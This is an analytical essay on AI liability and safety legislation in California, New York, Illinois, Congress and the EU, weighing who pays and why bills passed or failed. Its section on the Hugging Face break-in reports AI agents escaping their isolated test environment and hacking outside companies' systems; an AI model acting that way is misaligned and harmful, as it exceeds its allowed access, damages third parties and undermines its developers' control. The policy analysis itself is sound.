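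The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI thought such rules belonged at the federal level, and Meta, which gave its models away for others to modify, objected to the liability the bill would put on developers. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024). Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

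A year later, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI still preferred national rules, but after the signing its spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law could be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government." The title of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives a fair idea of how the two bills differed.

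### Did liability sink SB 1047?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

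Newsom did not mention liability in his veto message. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable," which suggests that lawsuits were not his main complaint. But the message was public, and he also noted in it that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He could have disliked the bill for its cost to industry and preferred to give other reasons.

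Governor Newsom signed SB 53 even though it met only one of his objections to SB 1047, which he had vetoed. SB 53 still singles out developers by size, and it doesn't treat high-risk uses differently from ordinary ones. This suggests that neither issue was his main reason for the veto.

SB 53 did meet Newsom's objection about evidence. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the next month to follow it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report, with its emphasis on transparency, "perhaps gave the green light" to the new version. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch."

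Between the two bills, Wiener dropped the liability provisions, the general duty of care, the yearly audits and the board, and gained the backing of the governor's experts. One veto and one signature are not enough to show how much each change affected the governor's decision.

Some evidence suggests that liability was not every developer's main objection. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to cut back enforcement before any harm occurred and concentrate on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It preferred the risk of a lawsuit after a disaster to having officials supervise its safety practices beforehand. The evidence that liability was the main objection includes Meta's complaint and the fact that New York and Illinois also left new liability for harm out of their laws.

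Newsom most likely wanted a bill that cost the industry little and that his own experts had recommended, which meant dropping liability along with other costs. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) fits this explanation, as it presents the law as a way to build public trust while innovation continues. National politics may also have helped. By then the Trump administration was pressing states to stop regulating AI, which gave a Democratic governor a partisan reason to sign an AI bill.

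CalCompute is weak evidence that subsidies pass easily. In 2024 the governor vetoed it along with the duties that Wiener had attached to it in SB 1047. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a statement from one of the bill's sponsors, listed access to CalCompute among what was lost through the veto. SB 53 made CalCompute law in 2025, but it only created a consortium to design the platform, and even that depended on a separate appropriation. The federal bills on CAISI would also need one.

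### New York's charge on developers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was stricter than SB 53. For example, it would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that the legislature pass amendments she had already negotiated, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. This common practice in New York lets a governor change a bill without vetoing it.

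Hochul objected that the original law imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki.

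The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates no private right to sue over violations, but it does not change people's existing rights.

New York's law makes large developers pay for their own oversight. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and orders the department to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. No such firm may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without "paying the required share." If a firm doesn't pay, the office can hold a hearing and order it to pay.

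This is a levy on a few AI developers, and it became law. The statute does not set a rate, a cap or a basis for dividing the charge among developers, such as revenue or number of models. The office has broad power to set these by regulation, but it can only charge for the cost of administering the law, so the sums should be small.

Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and five firms share the bill equally. Each owes $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of revenue even for the smallest firm that qualifies. Lobbying that cut the charge's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would be worth $100,000 to each firm and $500,000 to all five. A $1 million campaign would therefore lose money even if all five shared its cost, whereas any one of them would have paid for it alone in the earlier example of a $100 million levy. Olson's theory therefore predicts that firms will fight large levies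 and put up with small ones.

The firms also got lower fines in return. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill sent safety documents to the attorney general and that the final version added the new office. The charge that pays for the office was presumably added then too, in the same amendments that cut the fines by 90%. With a $1 million charge, a firm would expect to save money overall if it saw more than about a one-in-nine chance each year of a first violation.

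Precedent probably also helped the levy on AI companies win support. New York already funds its Department of Financial Services largely by charging the banks and insurers it regulates, so extending this method to AI companies may have looked more like routine administration than a new tax. The department also already knew how to collect the money.

New York's charge is evidence against the strong form of the common view, that no levy on a few AI firms can pass. It supports the idea that a program's cost affects its political chances more than who pays for it. CAISI, a $10 million federal testing center funded from general revenue, and the New York office, which is funded by a levy and probably costs no more, both became law without a major fight. The levy may be the more secure source of funding, because the New York office can bill the companies it oversees and CAISI cannot, although legislators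 still approve the office's spending in the state budget.

The case doesn't establish what would happen to a levy that raised hundreds of millions of dollars for safety research. The charge begins only when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and firms may object more once they see how much they owe.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It largely copies California's SB 53 but adds an audit requirement that California had dropped from its bill. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. Most of the law takes effect in 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), and the audit requirement follows on January 1, 2028.

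SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), a blog citing NBC News. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Like a levy, the audit requirement imposes a concentrated cost on developers, but they pay the auditor directly rather than the state. The requirement also gives auditing firms a reason to defend the law.

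The theory of entrepreneurial politics would not predict a unanimous House vote for a cost that falls on a few rich companies. But the companies weren't fighting the bill. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it in the legislature. The opposition to the audits came from TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, which complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

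The same complaint had been more effective in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills, including SB 53, that lost an audit requirement in the legislature. The committee suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit AI and by what standards. Illinois had no such framework either and told auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, so the committee's explanation seems incomplete. The support of the two leading developers is a more obvious difference between the two states.

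One reason AI developers would support a safety law is that complying may not cost them much. New York's legislature found that the major developers were already writing and publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law that requires a framework mostly affects firms that don't have one. The audit adds a real but limited expense. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped to shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could follow its own framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

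The developers also wanted state laws to be consistent. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction." Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Similar laws cost less to comply with, which matters to a company that expects some regulation whatever happens.

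Anthropic's view of mandatory testing had also changed. In 2024 it said such testing would probably come but needed careful development first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that government should be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane. SB 315 exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue. This spares most of Anthropic's small rivals, which weakens the suspicion, suggested by Stigler's theory, that an established firm would want rules they can't afford. Among the firms covered, those just above the threshold have the most reason to object to a fixed audit cost.

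In both states, trade associations opposed rules that the firms paying most of the cost accepted or supported. TechNet and the chamber of commerce have many members who will never train a frontier model, and those members may have worried that similar duties would later apply to them. Olson's theory explains this opposition poorly if one considers only who pays under the bill as written.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, drew press attention as a liability shield for developers. Pritzker signed a different bill, and Dougherty's account of the signing doesn't mention SB 3444. Its final status is unclear, so it isn't good evidence either way on whether a safe harbor can pass in Illinois.

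### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a safe harbor bill. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the private organizations the bill would empower to certify AI systems as safe. The version Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 kept little of the original legal protection.

| Version | What certification or an audit did for a developer in court |
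|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gave a defense against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Created a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| September 2026, signed | Counts as evidence, but does not decide the case |

Suppose a certified medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient is badly hurt. Under the first version, the developer would have won by showing the court its certificate, even if it had been careless. Under the second, the patient could still have won by proving carelessness. Patients in negligence cases have to prove that anyway, so the presumption already protected developers much less than the original defense.

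The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, so the jury can give it as much weight as it likes. A developer could probably have shown a jury an independent audit without the new law, so the provision adds very little. Audits are voluntary, and a developer is not liable merely for failing to meet the standards.

Trial lawyers opposed the safe harbor in SB 813, although Wilson's scheme classes safe harbors as client politics, which should pass easily. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) lists the Consumer Attorneys of California among the bill's opponents. The committee's staff also objected to the shield on principle, because immunity leaves injured people to bear losses that are not their fault. The lawyers' opposition fits the refinement about effective organization, since the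 lawyers who would represent future victims have a lobby even though the victims themselves do not.

The bill also lacked support from AI developers. Even when the bill included the full defense, the chamber of commerce opposed it, and its registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. Fathom would have gained from a market in certification, but it does not develop AI. Without developers pushing for the defense, legislators had little reason to oppose the trial lawyers over it.

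The bill still drew support after losing its liability shield. The Assembly committee's July 2026 list of supporters included Fathom, Omidyar Network and several safety groups, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. TechNet opposed the bill, and the chamber of commerce opposed it unless McNerney amended it. The Senate approved the final text by 37 to 0 on August 30. When Newsom signed it, Gizmodo described it as having the AI industry's approval and carried statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' support came after the shield was removed, so the shield can't have been the reason for it.

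The governor's working group of experts probably helped again, this time with SB 813. Senator McNerney's office said that the law, like SB 53, enacted one of the group's main recommendations. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Industry groups had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that the business of auditing AI was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. The two new laws partly answer that complaint and remove one of the industry's better arguments against mandatory audits in California.

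McNerney also dropped a small fee from SB 813. An earlier version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let a new state commission charge the certifying bodies for its costs. The signed law gives the work to an existing state agency instead and has no fee. California will pay for its voluntary program out of the state budget, whereas New York bills developers for overseeing them.

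## US federal bills on developer liability

California, New York and Illinois left people's existing rights to sue AI developers unchanged, but members of Congress have proposed changing them. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would make it easier to sue a developer, while the RISE Act of 2025 would block some lawsuits. Neither has had a floor vote. Since the bills were introduced, most of the bargaining has been about whether Congress should override state AI laws, and what developers should have to accept in return.

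### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gets into a hospital's computers and shuts them down. In a negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. A well-known test of reasonable care, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $4 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent under this test.

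Product liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. The hospital would have to show that the agent was defective, for example because of its design or because it lacked proper warnings. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the developer was negligent. A bigger obstacle is that courts have often treated software as a service or as speech, and product liability covers neither. This has begun to change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

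Full strict liability, which American courts apply to activities such as blasting, would make the developer pay even if the agent had no defect. In the example, the developer would buy the $4 million safeguard under either rule, because it saves more than it costs. Strict liability would also shift the remaining $5 million of expected yearly harm from the victims to the developer, raising a careful developer's yearly cost from $4 million to $9 million. A product that earned $7 million a year before these costs would stay on the market under negligence but be withdrawn under strict liability.

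Strict liability also encourages developers to take precautions that no court would think to ask about, such as extra research into why agents misbehave. A negligence rule rewards only the precautions that a judge or jury can recognize as reasonable, and these are hard to recognize when the technology changes every few months.

### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. Durbin had previewed it at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let an injured person sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A developer would have to pay for a dangerous defect even if it had "exercised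 all possible care." But the injured person would still have to prove a defect, so the bill is less strict than the liability rule for blasting.

The bill would make some of this easier to prove. In a case about careless design, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, even if nobody had found the specific fault. The definition of "design" also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product," so a developer could hardly defend itself by saying that it never designed its agent to hack.

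The bill would also forbid developers from using their terms of service to waive people's rights. It would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, and a law firm wrote in the National Law Review that this might raise problems of fairness and due process.

The bill has no size threshold, and its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations. A program that schedules hospital appointments might qualify. The cost would therefore fall on much of the software industry as well as a handful of frontier developers, which gives many more firms a reason to oppose the bill.

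Twelve organizations endorsed the Durbin-Hawley bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. They include several parents' groups, one AI company (Bria AI) and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the bill would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of using it to keep the United States ahead.

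Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) without cosponsors that June. The bill would give AI developers immunity from lawsuits only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer must have published a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behavior, and told professionals about its known failures. The developer would lose immunity if it had been reckless, or if it took more than 30 days to update these documents after finding a serious new flaw and the delay caused the harm.

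Suppose a doctor relies on an AI product that misreads a scan, and the patient is injured. The patient could sue the developer under the AI LEAD Act, but could usually sue only the doctor under the RISE Act. Lummis said in her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would keep their duty to check the product's output. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes liability as the "stick" and immunity of this kind as a "carrot" that, in principle, encourages companies to be open about how they work.

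| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors at introduction | Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | Lummis (R) |
| Effect on developers | New federal lawsuits over careless design, poor warnings, broken promises and defects | Immunity from lawsuits over errors in professional use, in return for disclosure |
| Effect on state law | Overrides conflicting laws but keeps stronger ones | Overrides state claims against immune developers |
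| Supporters | Trial lawyers, parents' groups, online safety groups | Lummis; developers of professional tools stand to gain |
| Opponents | Free-market critics such as Reason | Trial lawyers and the professions have reason to object |
| Stage in June 2026 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Senate Commerce Committee |

Under Wilson's scheme, safe harbors count as client politics, but the RISE Act is not a clear case. It would leave more of the risk with doctors, lawyers and their insurers, who are among the best organized groups in American politics.

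Neither bill had moved beyond committee by June 2026, according to BillTrack50 and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. Both will expire on January 3, 2027. Durbin and Lummis chose not to run for re-election in 2026, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner and the RISE Act would need a new sponsor.

### Should the developer pay?

The main argument for liability is that the developer is usually the party best able to prevent the harm. The developer chose the training methods, ran the tests and decided when to release the product, while a hospital attacked by an AI agent can't inspect that agent. If the developer has to pay for the damage, it will look for the cheapest way to avoid it, without officials having to identify that way in advance. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley making the argument as "if you break it, you pay for it."

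Supporters also point to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the groups behind the AI LEAD Act, said shielding social media companies at the outset was a "critical mistake".

A standard objection to liability is that nobody may be able to show what caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the developer's failure more likely than not caused it. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to plan attacks, and 60% of those attacks would have happened without it. No victim can show that their attack probably wouldn't have happened without the chatbot, so the developer pays nothing, although it is responsible for 40% of the damage. If only 40% would have happened anyway, every victim can win, and the developer pays for all the damage, including the 40% it didn't cause. In practice, nobody is likely to know the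 percentage. UIC Law Library adds that AI systems can change after release, and that developers, data providers and users may all have contributed to the harm.

This objection is much weaker when an agent does the damage without a criminal's help, because then no one stands between the developer and the victim.

Insurance is a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million in an AI accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, give or take $10 million. But if all 10,000 firms use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million, but few insurers could survive a year with $10 billion in claims.

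A developer that can't buy enough insurance may go bankrupt after a disaster, which would leave victims unpaid and gives the developer too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. This is a good argument against relying on liability alone, but liability can still be useful for smaller harms. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. Developers would then pay for the risk while they still had the money. The AI LEAD Act has no such provision.

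Liability could also be hard on small developers and on those who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A large company can hire lawyers, monitor how customers use its model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A developer that has released its model's weights can't recall the copies and may have earned nothing from them.

The AI LEAD Act gives developers some protection when others modify their models, since a developer would not be strictly liable for harm "solely caused by" a substantial modification. But if someone strips the safeguards from an open model and uses it to write malicious software, the modification isn't the only cause, because the model could already write code. The exception also doesn't cover changes that the developer authorized or could reasonably have anticipated, and people who publish open models expect others to modify them. A small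 developer would have good reason to worry about how a court would read the exception.

### Preemption as the price of federal rules

The technology industry would rather follow one set of federal rules than many state ones. In 2025, 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That spring, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their budget reconciliation bill. Senate Republicans made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money to get it past the Byrd rule, which limits reconciliation to budget matters.

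On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered the amendment after abandoning a compromise she had negotiated with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they would lose.

Still, the ban should have passed easily under the usual explanation, because its benefits were concentrated on AI companies and its costs were spread over the public. It failed partly because some of the losers were organized. Forty state attorneys general had objected, as had many Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians who feared losing state protection against AI copies of their voices. It also failed because it offered its opponents very little. Developers would have escaped state rules without accepting any federal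 ones.

President Trump tried another approach that December, ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The main congressional proposals of 2026 instead paired preemption with duties for developers. In March, Blackburn released a nearly 300-page draft that would make developers liable for negligence and defects. Several of its provisions closely match the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would override certain state AI laws but let states pass stronger ones. The draft is unusual in offering victims something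 in exchange for preemption, since most later proposals made developers answer to the government instead.

The bargain that got furthest was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, or about $30 million for a violation lasting a month, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

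Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Another trade group, TechNet, had opposed yearly audits in Illinois, which didn't come with preemption. The groups have different members, but the contrast suggests that the industry values preemption highly. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticized the preemption clause. Several House Democrats who worked on AI policy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

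Lori Trahan's office argued in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state safety laws into national standards. Saxena paraphrased her office as saying that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws "would be federalized." Federalizing them would presumably also have ended New York's charge on developers.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced on July 23, 2026, retains the safety duties. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk." The government would collect the penalties, so someone injured by a violation would gain nothing directly.

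By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a model's release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI-designed biological weapons, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

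A duty of care normally lets an injured person sue whoever breaches it. In the Senate talks, the term seems to have meant something closer to inspection. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a later Reuters report carried by Business Standard, describes the duty as a power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had published no text by September 14, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), so the details could easily have changed.

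Anthropic proposed a similar trade in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company's draft bill would require testing and independent evaluation, let the government block dangerous models with a judge's approval, and override certain state laws. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law." Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

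| Proposal | What developers would accept | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Nothing | Most AI laws, for up to ten years |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Liability for negligence and defects | Some AI laws, but not stronger protections |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and fines | Laws on how companies build models, for three years |
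| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty of care; blocking of unsafe models | Laws on certain catastrophic risks |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Testing and evaluation; blocking with a judge's approval | Certain laws, including some of California's |
| FRONTIER Act redraft, November 2026 | More incident reporting; audits of AI that helps build AI | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

After the midterms, Democrats had less reason to accept preemption of state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. States could then pass stricter laws, so developers would still face different rules in different states. That is probably one reason Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Preemption may also have become more valuable to developers, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships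 and more states may pass strict laws.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment during an OpenAI test and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests.

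This was close to an ideal case for supporters of liability, because no criminal directed the agents, the victim was an identifiable business, and the developer had chosen to run the test without some of its usual safeguards. It also exposed a gap in the law, because the main federal anti-hacking statute generally applies only to people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. For five days, Hugging Face also would not have known whom to sue. Liability works only if victims can find out whose agent harmed them, which may require a separate duty to report incidents.

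The first bills after the break-in didn't concern compensation. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed testing before release and voluntary incident reporting. A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The FRONTIER Act appeared that week, but most of its duties were already in the June draft, so the break-in didn't prompt them.

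The White House preferred a voluntary approach. In July it considered a regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees brokerage firms and charges them for its costs. On September 29 it instead produced an accord with leading AI companies. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding." At a Senate hearing the next day, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

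Opponents of new laws can cite the accord in support of their position, and companies can leave it with little consequence. Existing law still applies to the companies that signed. For example, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida went further and sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

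### What changed after the break-in

At the September 30 Senate hearing, which Hawley chaired, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, as Grande (2026) reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. About a week later, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable.

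Hawley's hacking bill is much narrower than the AI LEAD Act. It covers only hacking, and a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, though executives could go to prison. Peltzman's model would predict a weakened bill of this kind, but Hawley may have written it simply because hacking was in the news.

On October 7, Trahan released a discussion draft of a third bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, the test is whether the AI system caused harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it. This resembles the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them carefully. If courts read the bill that way, Hugging Face wouldn't have to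 prove that OpenAI was careless, only that a person who did what the agents did would have broken the law.

The CLAIM Act would leave state law in place, so unlike the FRONTIER Act, it offers developers nothing in return. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed enforceable safety standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*; National Law Review).

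Neither chamber has held a floor vote on a developer liability bill, so none of this shows that the break-in created a majority for liability. Hawley had already joined Durbin in 2025, and Krishnan notes that Hawley's position still put him at odds with much of his party. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, though a single senator's objection is enough to block fast-tracking.

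There is better evidence that the break-in made Republicans more willing to regulate developers in other ways. Thune said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without losing the AI race. House members cited the break-in when they launched their AI safety caucus in November, and 7 of the 26 founding members were Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Neither Thune's comment nor the caucus's launch committed anyone to letting victims sue.

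An Annenberg survey early in 2026 found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a different survey in October, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. The questions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that support for regulation was already high before the break-in. If the break-in affected voters, it probably made them care more about a view they already held. Under Culpepper's theory, that kind of change should weaken business.

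As a result of the elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members in January 2027. If they all supported a liability bill, they would need four Republican senators to end debate, and Hawley could be one of them. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI rules, so a veto is the larger obstacle.

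Trahan plans to introduce legislation on independent safety assessments and companies' legal responsibility for harm, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. The National Law Review suggests that AI measures could avoid a standalone veto if Congress attached them to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to stop them, but Republicans who dislike liability could refuse to support the bill until its sponsors removed the liability provision.

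## The European Union's two liability proposals

Unlike Congress, the European Union (EU) has passed a liability law for AI developers. In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published two liability bills on the same day. The revised Product Liability Directive, which became law in 2024, covers producers of almost everything and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. The AI Liability Directive covered only AI, and the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

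An EU bill of this kind needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote. The Commission can withdraw a bill before they agree. Once a directive is adopted, each country still has to write its rules into national law.

### A fire and a job application

The revised product law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), imposes strict liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and even a careful manufacturer must pay for the resulting damage. AI developers count as manufacturers whether they sell a program outright or offer it over the internet. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes.

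Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a family's home. After a software update, it overheats the boiler and starts a fire that injures one of the children. If the family sues the company that makes the system, they have to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records for the update. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the link would be excessively difficult, the family only has to show that the defect or link is likely.

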